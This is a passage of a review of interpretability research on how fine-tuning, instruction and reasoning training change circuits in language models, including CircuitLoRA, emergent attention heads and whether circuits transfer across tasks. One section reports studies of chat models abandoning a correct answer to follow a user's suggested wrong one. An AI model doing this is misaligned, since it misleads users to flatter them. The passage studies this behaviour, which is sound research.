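The paper's appendices repeat the comparison with full fine-tuning and two other methods that train few parameters: AdaLoRA, which adjusts the ranks of LoRA adapters during training, and IA3, which learns only factors that scale the model's activations. Edges changed more than nodes with every method, though IA3 changed the circuits least. The pattern also held for addition and subtraction in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The largest model, OPT, changed most, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. These tests make it unlikely that the result is specific to Pythia or LoRA, but they all use the same counting method.

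### Why the result differs from entity tracking

Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Prakash and colleagues, who found that most of Llama's entity-tracking heads kept their roles. The two results are closer than they seem, because Prakash and colleagues compared heads, which are nodes, and the Pythia circuits also kept most of their nodes. Nobody counted the changed edges in the entity-tracking circuit, and there might have been many there too.

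The thresholds also differ. Prakash and colleagues kept every head that contributed enough to the circuit's accuracy, so their circuits could grow. When a circuit always has 5% of the edges, each new edge has to displace another. Old connections would then drop out of the circuit even if fine-tuning left them intact and strengthened some new ones.

A model's initial ability at a task probably also affects how much its circuit changes. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. It summed the absolute changes in the edges' causal effects, which avoids the need for a cut-off. Circuits changed less on tasks the model had already mastered, although a pronoun task with an initial accuracy above 85% still produced a large change. This measure can't distinguish rewiring from strengthening. If every edge's effect doubled,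 the total would be large even though the model still used the same edges in the same proportions.

A more direct comparison would run the base Pythia model's circuit with the fine-tuned weights, as Prakash and colleagues did with Llama's circuit. If that circuit kept most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, the changes in edges would matter much less. Wang and colleagues don't report this test.

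### CircuitLoRA

Wang and colleagues next asked whether the changed edges could guide training. Their method, CircuitLoRA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model, and find its circuit before and after.
2. Calculate how much each edge's score changed, and combine the changes into a score for each layer.
3. Select the five layers with the highest scores.
4. Return to the base model and train it again, with higher-rank LoRA adapters in those five layers than in the other 19.

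The smaller version uses rank 32 in the selected layers and rank 8 elsewhere. The control, RandomLoRA, has the same ranks and number of trainable parameters, but its five layers are chosen at random. The last column below compares the learning rate in CircuitLoRA's selected layers with the rate in its other layers.

| Task | LoRA, rank 16 throughout | Five random layers | Five selected layers | Selected minus random | Relative learning rate |
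|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction within 300 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 5.2 | 1.3 or 1.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sequences | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Least common multiple | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Linear functions | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

CircuitLoRA also beat the control on the other four ranges of addition and subtraction, and on all nine test sets in a larger version. Wang and colleagues report that it improved on standard LoRA by an average of 2.46%. The random-layer control makes this much better evidence than Mishra's targeted LoRA for summarisation. However, the gain on multiplication and division is only two questions out of 400.

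The learning rates are a more serious problem. The advantage over random layers was largest on sequences, where the selected layers had twice the learning rate of the rest, and smallest on multiplication and division, where they had a lower rate than the rest. The paper doesn't give RandomLoRA's learning rates. If it used a single rate throughout, some of CircuitLoRA's advantage may come from faster training. Faster training can't explain why the larger version scored 93.0 against 92.0 on least common multiples, where the selected layers had a much lower rate, but that gap is five questions out of 500.

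The variation between runs is uncertain too. According to the paper, each score is the mean of five runs. On a 400-question test, one run's score is always a multiple of 0.25, while a mean of five can be any multiple of 0.05. All nine scores for models trained on multiplication and division are multiples of 0.25, which is very unlikely for averages, so they look like scores from single runs.

The description of the larger version also contains an error. It lists rank 64 in the selected layers and 32 elsewhere, but reports fewer parameters than a model with rank 32 throughout, which is impossible. The published parameter count fits a rank of 16 elsewhere. The error doesn't affect the comparison with random layers, since that version has the same parameter count.

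Two design choices may also have favoured CircuitLoRA. The test questions were also used to find the circuits, and so to select the layers, but this probably helped little with only five layers to choose. The choice of control may matter more, because edge changes for addition were concentrated in the middle of the network, while the control's five random layers will usually include some near the ends. Zhao and colleagues found that training only an inner block of layers can work better than training them all. A control with five adjacent middle layers would show whether using the circuit to choose layers works better than simply choosing middle ones.

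### Two-step sums

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the circuit for a combined task, such as (61 − 45) × 45, from the circuits for its parts. They merged the addition and subtraction circuit with the multiplication and division circuit into a union circuit, then compared its highest-scoring edges with those of the combined task's own circuit.

| Circuits compared | Shared edges in top 100 | In top 500 | In top 1,000 |
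|---|---|---|---|
| Union and combined task | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition and multiplication tasks | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition and sequence tasks | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union has the highest overlap, but the two controls aren't comparable to it because they compare single-task circuits with each other rather than with the combined circuit. The addition circuit alone might share just as many edges with the combined circuit, and so might the union of two less relevant circuits, such as those for sequences and linear functions. A fair test would compare each of these with the combined circuit.

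The combined circuit may also omit much of the subtraction, one of the two steps it is supposed to contain, because of how the prompts were corrupted. In both published examples, only the number after the brackets changes, as when (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88. A decoder processes the bracketed part before it reaches the changed number, so its activations at the bracketed tokens are the same for both prompts. EAP-IG multiplies by the difference between the two activations, so anything the model calculates at those tokens gets a score of zero.

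The union circuit still helped somewhat in choosing layers. The base model got 0.9% of the two-step sums right. CircuitLoRA reached 67.2% using the combined task's own circuit and 65.5% using the union circuit, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 64.7% for ordinary LoRA at rank 32. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions. If there were 1,000, as there were for addition, the 3.2-point gap between the union circuit and random layers would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

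### What better tuning can prove

Even with a perfect control, CircuitLoRA's success would show only that the selected layers are good ones to update. Updating a layer can improve arithmetic even if that layer doesn't do the calculation. For example, the update might pass clearer information to later layers that do the calculation, or make up for an earlier error.

Research on editing facts had already treated these questions separately. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly. One such fact is that the Space Needle is in Seattle. To locate it, they added noise to the landmark's name, which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied values from the undisturbed run into a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned. In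 a separate step, they edited a single layer's MLP weights to make the model give a false answer.

A fact's location was a poor guide to where to edit it. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between how strongly a fact was located there and how well the edit worked was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that there was little variation to explain, since average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

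Comparisons with random locations can mislead as well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama, answer questions more truthfully. They selected the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each selected head worked far better than doing the same at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special.

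The advantage largely disappeared when they trained the edits instead of using fixed vectors, so the original gap had come mostly from a weak way of editing. Trained edits at 16 random heads were often as effective as those at the selected heads, and both worked nearly as well as tuning the heads' output weights throughout the model. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were each enough alone.

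CircuitLoRA's advantage may partly have a similar cause. Raising ordinary LoRA's rank from 8 to 32 improved accuracy on sequences from 79.6% to 92.7%, so the smaller adapters were far from the best result. In the larger version of CircuitLoRA, the gap between selected and random layers on sequences fell from 10.5 points to 2.5. With enough capacity and training, the choice of layers might hardly matter.

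CircuitLoRA trains a new model, so it can't show whether the five layers account for the improvement in an ordinary fine-tuned model. Restoring the base weights in those layers, as Perlman and colleagues did for search ranking, would test that directly.

### Predicting the circuit before training

CircuitLoRA needs a fine-tuned model before it can choose where to fine-tune. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), an October preprint, instead selects layers by zeroing parts of the frozen base model. It reports better results than adapting every layer, with 70% fewer parameters, on 11 reasoning tasks. But zeroing parts of the base model shows which parts it relies on now, which may be a poor guide to where to tune it for a task it can't yet do.

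Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, an August preprint, try to predict which components will matter after training. They fine-tune the model very briefly, on 1% of the data with 1% of the usual learning rate, and calculate how this alters each component's attribution score. They then extrapolate in the same direction:

predicted score = base score + ½ × (s₀ + s_K) × K

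Here s₀ is the score's initial rate of change per step, where one step is the size of the brief run, and s_K is the estimated rate after K steps. Suppose a component's score is 0.10 in the base model, and the rate is 0.002 at the start and 0.004 after 50 steps. The predicted score is 0.10 + ½ × 0.006 × 50 = 0.25. The method averages the predictions for ten values of K, then assigns higher LoRA ranks to components with higher predicted scores.

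They compared this in Mistral-7B with other ways of assigning the same set of ranks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Ranks assigned by | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99.64 | 96.86 | 76.41 |
| Scores in the base model | 99.75 | 96.33 | 83.52 |
| Scores after the brief run | 99.96 | 96.21 | 99.60 |
| Predicted scores | 100.00 | 97.55 | 100.00 |

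The base model's scores were hardly better than chance except on arithmetic. On arithmetic, the brief run made the largest difference and extrapolation added only 0.4 points, although the paper reports a larger benefit on harder sums. The arithmetic questions are easier than those given to Pythia because the model chooses from seven options, including some words or random letters. The language scores need checking because the paper's main results give 87.55 for the same method, exactly ten points lower.

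The predictions were only modestly accurate. On four other tasks, including the indirect-object task, the 50 components with the highest predicted scores included 28% to 36% of the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. The base model's top 50 included 18% to 24%. Both are well above chance.

These figures may also be too favourable. Chen, Zhu and Wang chose the range of K for each task by checking which values gave the most overlap with the fully fine-tuned model, then reported the overlap with that same model. They also trained a small network to choose K, but its training target was the same overlap. They found that tasks the base model already does well need a small K and tasks it fails need a larger one, which could offer a rule for choosing K without the fully fine-tuned model.

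Better tuning didn't clearly depend on identifying the final circuit. Using scores from the brief run to target tuning raised arithmetic accuracy from 83.52% to 99.60%. But on the four tasks with overlap figures, those scores matched the final model's components no better overall than the base model's scores did. Even among the highest-ranked components, the base score was at least ten times smaller than the extrapolated change. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the initial direction of training and very little on the circuit the model starts with.

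## Reasoning and instruction training: new heads or retuned old ones

Most of the fine-tuning described so far teaches a narrow task, such as addition or summarising news. Turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model takes much broader training, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers that the model writes itself, often using an automatic check for correctness. One study reports attention heads that emerge during this kind of training, while another traces a behaviour of chat models to heads the base model already had.

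### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These baseline models had already been instruction-trained, so a head that is new relative to them could already have existed in the base model.

The study covers three kinds of reasoning training. For distillation, it used Qwen models that the company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. For SFT, Park and colleagues trained the 1.5B model themselves on a public set of reasoning traces, which is essentially the same kind of training. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of 16 answers to each problem and every answer gets a score relative to the group:

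advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Park and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. The baseline circuit of the 1.5B model has 56 heads.

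| Training of the 1.5B model | Emergent heads | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (by DeepSeek) | 32 | not given |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 34 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GRPO on the same problems | 19 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| GRPO on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Distillation kept about two-thirds of the baseline's heads and all of its MLP blocks, and added the new heads. With SFT, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most of them stayed. With GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit. Park and colleagues report that the number of new heads followed the reward, though they give no correlation coefficient. They interpret this pattern as a search in which training adds heads and drops those that don't help. But heads near the cut-off would also come and go without any search, as edges did when Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts.

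The learning rate was also 40 times higher for SFT than for GRPO on the same problems, which makes its effect hard to separate from the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO in Llama-3.2-1B used an even lower rate and still activated many heads after step 500. That result also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce only a small set of new heads. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama had more to learn because it was weaker at mathematics.

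The location of the new heads also differed between training methods and between models. In Qwen, they appeared mainly in the early and middle layers during distillation and in the middle and late layers during SFT, although both methods teach a model to imitate written reasoning. In Llama, the heads that appeared during SFT were in the early and middle layers.

### How a strengthened head can look new

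A fixed cut-off can make a head seem new when an edge's score has risen only slightly. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and removed those below a threshold of 0.1. Suppose a head's only important edge scores 0.09 in the baseline and 0.11 after training. The head appears only in the second circuit, so it counts as emergent, though the edge's score has risen by less than a quarter.

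They also calculated a graded measure of change for each head:

effect = (importance after − importance before) / (importance after + importance before)

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and in the example it should be 0.02/0.20, or 0.10. But a head's importance is the sum of its edge scores after the cut-off is applied, so its importance before training is 0 and the effect comes out as 1. This calculation omits a step that rescales each model's scores to total 1. The measure therefore can't distinguish a head that was just below the cut-off from one that did nothing.

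The prompts are a bigger problem. For the trained model, the clean prompt contains the start of its own answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt contains the start of the baseline's, such as "To determine the molecular". For the baseline, the two are reversed. Both circuits therefore reflect the contrast between two ways of starting an answer, before much mathematics has been done. Because the metric is the divergence from the clean prompt's output, and the two models get different clean prompts, even identical models could have different circuits.

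In the same paper, Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can turn explicit reasoning on or off through a setting in the prompt, with the same weights. They found no heads used only with reasoning on, but many more heads entered the circuit with reasoning off. Changing the prompt can therefore make a head emerge, by their definition, without further training.

### Removing the new heads

Park and colleagues tested the emergent heads by setting the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The scores are percentages correct on two years of AIME, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on AMC, an easier mathematics contest.

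| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, baseline only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, baseline only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
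| 7B, TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5B model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score, but removing the baseline's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 in the smaller model amounts to one problem, and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 in the larger model amounts to four.

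The scores of zero for the TriviaQA heads show that this kind of ablation can break a small model completely, regardless of whether the heads are involved in reasoning. Park and colleagues did not test random sets of heads for comparison. In a pilot test that replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros, removing either the emergent or the baseline heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the two groups.

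Removing heads that emerged during SFT had a much larger effect, cutting the AIME score from 13.3% to 0 and the AMC score from 38.5% to almost 0. But 13.3% and 38.5% are exactly the untrained baseline's scores elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that the ablation was done in the baseline. If so, those heads were already essential before SFT.

In another test, which certainly used the baseline, Park and colleagues scaled the outputs of heads that had emerged during GRPO on GSM8K. Halving them lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3% and raised the score on MATH, another set of contest problems, from 56% to 63%. Multiplying them by 1.3 also lowered AIME to 3.3% and raised MATH to 60.2%. Oddly, opposite changes had similar effects, and the AIME figures again involve few problems. But if these heads affect the baseline's answers at all, the later training can't have created them.

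### Four cues and a few shared heads

*Many Biases, One Circuit* studies how models abandon a right multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong one. Most base models already do this. The study ranked attention heads by how often replacing a head's output with its output from the prompt without the cue restored the right answer. Replacing the outputs of the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

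To test whether the same heads work for several types of cue, the study chose eight heads using three types and tested them on the fourth. The table shows how many of the changed answers these heads reversed.

| Cue left out when choosing heads | What the prompt contains | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user writes "I think the answer is B" | 90% | 75% |
| Prior commitment | A fake earlier answer attributed to the model | 98% | 60% |
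| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact about the wrong option | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong example | The same question earlier, with a wrong answer | 93% | 69% |

Random heads reversed only 1% to 6%. Each figure is based on just 32 to 40 changed answers, but the transfer between cues is clear in both models. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads, and the top eight reversed only 44% across all four cues.

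The heads may work across all four cues partly because they write the chosen letter into the output, a step every cue requires. *Many Biases, One Circuit* acknowledges that its heads may overlap with the general answer-selection heads found in earlier work. With open-ended questions, where there is no letter to choose, patching the circuit reversed only 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, compared with up to 7.1% and 5.4% for random heads. Patching the same heads when the question itself has changed, so that a different letter is correct, would show whether they are specific to cues.

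The study divides the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and writers, which attend elsewhere but restore many right answers when patched. The evidence for the proposed route from readers to writers is weaker than the evidence that the writers matter, because the study tested the route only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effects of randomly chosen heads from nearby layers.

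### Putting the old weights back

If instruction training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their old weights should reduce it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model chose the suggested wrong option on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and 81% to 82% after. Copying the key and value weights that those heads use also made little difference.

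The copied heads still receive their input from the trained layers below them, so the difference between the models could be in those layers. Copying in the other direction, from the chat model into the base model, suggests that it is. Copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised the base model's cue-following from 21% to 57%, and copying the first 12 layers in full raised it to 90%. Part of the increase may come from understanding the chat format, since these copies also made the base model better at answering ordinary questions.

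Prompt format explains much of the apparent difference in cue-following between base and chat models. On questions that both models answered correctly without a cue, base Llama never followed the cue in chat format, while the chat version followed it 47.5% of the time. In plain text, the base model followed it 75% of the time and the chat version 58%. Testing only in chat format would have made cue-following look like a product of instruction training.

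Very little training was enough to bring out cue-following in chat format. The study fine-tuned base Llama with LoRA for 50 updates on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. The model then followed cues at least as often as Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads that had been found earlier in Meta's own chat model reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

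Placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised cue-following in the base model from 22% to 69% without any further training. A closer comparison tested the dialogue turns against the same text without the chat roles. It used 41 combinations of question and cue, drawn from only 11 questions, that the model got right without the cue in both formats. The model followed the cue on 46% of them with the chat roles and on none without. Heads that respond to a change in the prompt alone must have existed already, although training could still change what they do.

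### Swapping attention between training stages

*Many Biases, One Circuit* then examined the last stage, in which reinforcement learning follows DPO. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after reinforcement learning than after DPO, and the difference was usually less than 0.08. The one exception was a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights had barely changed.

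To find where the increase came from, the study ran one version of a model with the attention patterns that the other version produced on the same prompt. It did this in six middle layers, just below the first reader head, and left everything else alone. The share of the difference that the swap transfers is

M = (effect after the swap − receiver's own effect) / (donor's effect − receiver's own effect)

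where the effect is the rise in the wrong option's probability. If a cue raises it by 0.30 in the DPO version and 0.36 in the final version, and the DPO version reaches 0.34 with the borrowed attention patterns, M is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. The study fixed its interpretation in advance, though only in a private log. An M of 0.6 or more counts as substantial transfer and 0.3 to 0.6 as partial. Anything below 0.3, or with a confidence interval that includes zero, counts as none.

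For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. For two new types of cue, M ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in the three cases where the stages differed measurably. The 0.6 rule applies to transfer between two versions of a model, not to the transfer of the eight heads between cues.

The criterion was that the middle layers transfer more than twice as much as any control set, but in Tulu some random sets of layers transferred 0.63 to 0.74. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. When that layer was also excluded, all 20 new random sets in each model stayed below 0.3. Swapping attention only in the layers with the reader heads moved Tulu slightly in the wrong direction. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing route partly by changing attention in the layers that feed it, but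 the change did not take place in the heads that looked most suggestive in the first analysis.

### Changes in whole layers

Two further studies compare larger parts of the network. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their chat versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not.

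Laubrock uses d′ to measure how well a model's answers separate AI text from human text. A d′ of 0 is chance, about 1 means the model ranks an AI text as more AI-like than a human one 76% of the time, and a negative value means it tends to rank them the wrong way round. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. By contrast, it repaired several base models' poor answers about whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true.

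To find where these changes came from, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. For authorship, tested with the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the change came from the weights of early layers. The change in judging negated statements came from the middle layers, so the same broad training can act in different places for different tasks. Laubrock also copied internal vectors between the versions. From the middle of the network onwards, the vectors at the question and answer positions carried the change in authorship judgements, but those at the text itself did not. As in the entity-tracking model, a change can become visible well above the weights that produced it.

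This supports the view that post-training changes how a model uses information it already had. It doesn't show whether any head gained a new role, because the joined models swap every head and MLP block in the chosen layers at once.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a more drastic change. They compared two 7-billion-parameter decoders with masked diffusion models made from them by further training, and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each. An ordinary decoder writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. The numbers of shared edges below were calculated from the paper's Jaccard indices. The last column gives the average layer, weighted by importance.

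| Task | Models | Shared edges | Average layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Reach a target number | Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
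| Fill in a missing phrase | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The first two tasks depend mainly on earlier text, and the last two on the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models mostly kept the old computation for the first two tasks and reorganised it for the last two. The depths fit this conclusion fairly well, since the largest shifts are in the last four rows. The shared edges fit it less well, because the Qwen pair shares more edges for filling in a phrase than for the indirect-object task.

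The overlaps depend on a cut-off, as does the count of emergent heads. But a fall from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8 is too large for the cut-off to explain, and the pattern held when Kong and colleagues kept as few as 50 edges, so it is good evidence that further training can move the most important computation a long way. They caution that the training objective, the data and the way of generating text all changed together, and that the 1,000 edges aren't complete circuits.

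### Telling a new head from a strengthened one

The studies reporting emergent heads and those reporting pre-existing heads mostly answer different questions. Park and colleagues asked which heads rank highly when a model begins an answer in its own style. *Many Biases, One Circuit* tested whether the behaviour still works when certain heads have their old weights. A head could count as both emergent and pre-existing if it entered the top-scoring set after training with its weights almost unchanged. The two studies also examined very different behaviours. Most base models already follow cues, so *Many Biases, One Circuit* had an existing mechanism to find, and its result is little evidence about whether long mathematical reasoning needs new heads.

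The claim that training retunes existing heads has better support than the claim that it creates new ones, because it rests on interventions in the model both before and after training. Park and colleagues' tests do not establish whether any of the heads they identified is new.

A direct test would give both models the same text, such as a half-finished solution in which the next number depends on a calculation, and a corrupted version with one of the earlier numbers changed. The researcher would score every head without a cut-off. For each candidate head, they would then restore all its pre-trained weights and measure how much the fine-tuned model's performance drops. They would also check what the pre-trained version of the head does with the input it receives in the fine-tuned model, both with and without its output amplified.

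| Trained model with the head's old weights | Old head on the trained model's input | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Performs as well as before | Either result | The head's own weights didn't need to change |
| Performs worse | Helps with the answer, but less | Training strengthened the head |
| Performs worse | Doesn't help, even when amplified | The head has a new role |

Backup heads could hide a drop in performance when a single head is restored, so the test would also need to restore groups of heads, with random heads from the same layers for comparison. This would take little compute for the 34 heads that emerged during SFT in the 1.5B model. Repeating the training with different seeds would be more important, because heads can replace one another during ordinary training, and a head that has a new role in only one run may have taken over a function that another head performed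 before.

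## Whether a circuit holds for other versions of a task and for other tasks

Researchers used prompts of a single form to find and test most of the circuits described so far. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the form of the prompts, and ran the circuit for one version on prompts from another version of the same task. They did this in GPT-2 small and in two instruction-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

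### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

The tasks are identifying the indirect object in a sentence, answering questions about which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated list of names. Versions of a task differ in complexity (two boxes or eight), syntax (active or passive sentences) or domain (people called Mary and John, or Person X and Person Y). Each comparison changes only one of these.

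For every version, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts. To test whether the circuit for version A transfers to version B, they calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of B's own circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise floor, which is how much a circuit's score can vary with the choice of test prompts. Each version's floor was estimated by scoring its own circuit on two random resamples of its test prompts, repeating this 2,000 times, and taking the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores. Each comparison uses the larger of the two versions' floors, and the median floor was 0.056.

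| Task | Versions | Pairs tested, all models | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 17 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task supplies about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Circuits for repeated lists transferred every time.

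One of the largest failures came from changing only which box the question was about. Qwen was given a list of eight boxes and had to name the object in one of them. On questions about the eighth box, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93, while the first-box circuit scored 0.27. The eighth-box circuit did transfer to questions about the first box, scoring 1.22 compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. (The paper's text gives the first-box circuit's score on these questions as 0.93, but the full results list 0.80.)

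When a circuit transferred in only one direction, it was often from the harder version of a task to the easier one. In Llama, the circuit for indirect-object sentences with three names scored 0.98 on sentences with two names, higher than the two-name circuit's 0.90. The two-name circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three names. Transfer from three names to two was also better than the reverse in the other two models, as was transfer from eight boxes to two. The circuit for the harder version may contain everything the easier one needs, but Rai and colleagues point out that two separate mechanisms that share some parts could produce the same pattern.

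They consider the seven pairs that failed in both directions their strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Some of these failures are mild, because the rule counts any shortfall above the noise floor as a failure. In three of the seven pairs, one of the two circuits scored at least 0.91 on the other version.

Circuits most consistently failed to transfer between indirect-object sentences with names and those with letters. This happened in both directions in all three models, with transferred circuits scoring 0.56 to 0.79 and each version's own circuit scoring 0.73 to 0.93. Rai and colleagues also found the failure in GPT-2 small when they patched every edge instead of estimating the effects. However, replacing names with letters changes more than the vocabulary. The letter prompts end with "Person", which also comes just before each letter earlier in the sentence,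 so the model could find the candidates from what followed "Person" before. It can't do that with ordinary names.

The noise floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not for variation between searches. Two searches on the same version can return circuits that differ in faithfulness, so some of the smaller failures might have occurred even if the version had not changed. Applying the rule to pairs of circuits found for the same version would show how many.

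### Why overlap is a poor guide to transfer

Overlap was lowest for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts (median 0.45). It didn't distinguish pairs in which both circuits worked on the other's prompts (median 0.54) from pairs in which only one did (0.55). For comparison, circuits from two separate halves of the same version's prompts had an overlap of 0.58.

Individual pairs of circuits differ more than the medians suggest. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers had an overlap of 0.36, yet their scores matched to two decimal places on both kinds of sum. In Qwen, the circuits for the third and eighth boxes had a higher overlap, 0.46, but neither transferred to the other's task.

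Part of the reason is that overlap is symmetric, unlike transfer. Suppose a hard version of a task needs edges a, b and c, and an easy version needs only a and b. The overlap is 2/3 in either direction, but only the hard version's circuit can do both versions.

A few missing edges can also make a circuit fail, as in the year-span example from Hanna and colleagues. They recommend comparing tasks by faithfulness instead of overlap. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit is reused on altered prompts, but with additional input edges. The original circuit would therefore have most of the edges needed for those prompts but lack some.

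The opposite can also happen, because a circuit of a fixed size may include many unnecessary edges, and two circuits may then differ mainly in those edges. Rai and colleagues' experiments with mixed tasks suggest that this is common.

### One circuit for two tasks

The next table shows how well Llama's circuit for each task did on the other three. Each row is the task used to find the circuit, and each column is the task used to test it.

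| Circuit found on | Addition | Boxes | Indirect object | Repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Repeated lists | 0.55 | −0.12 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

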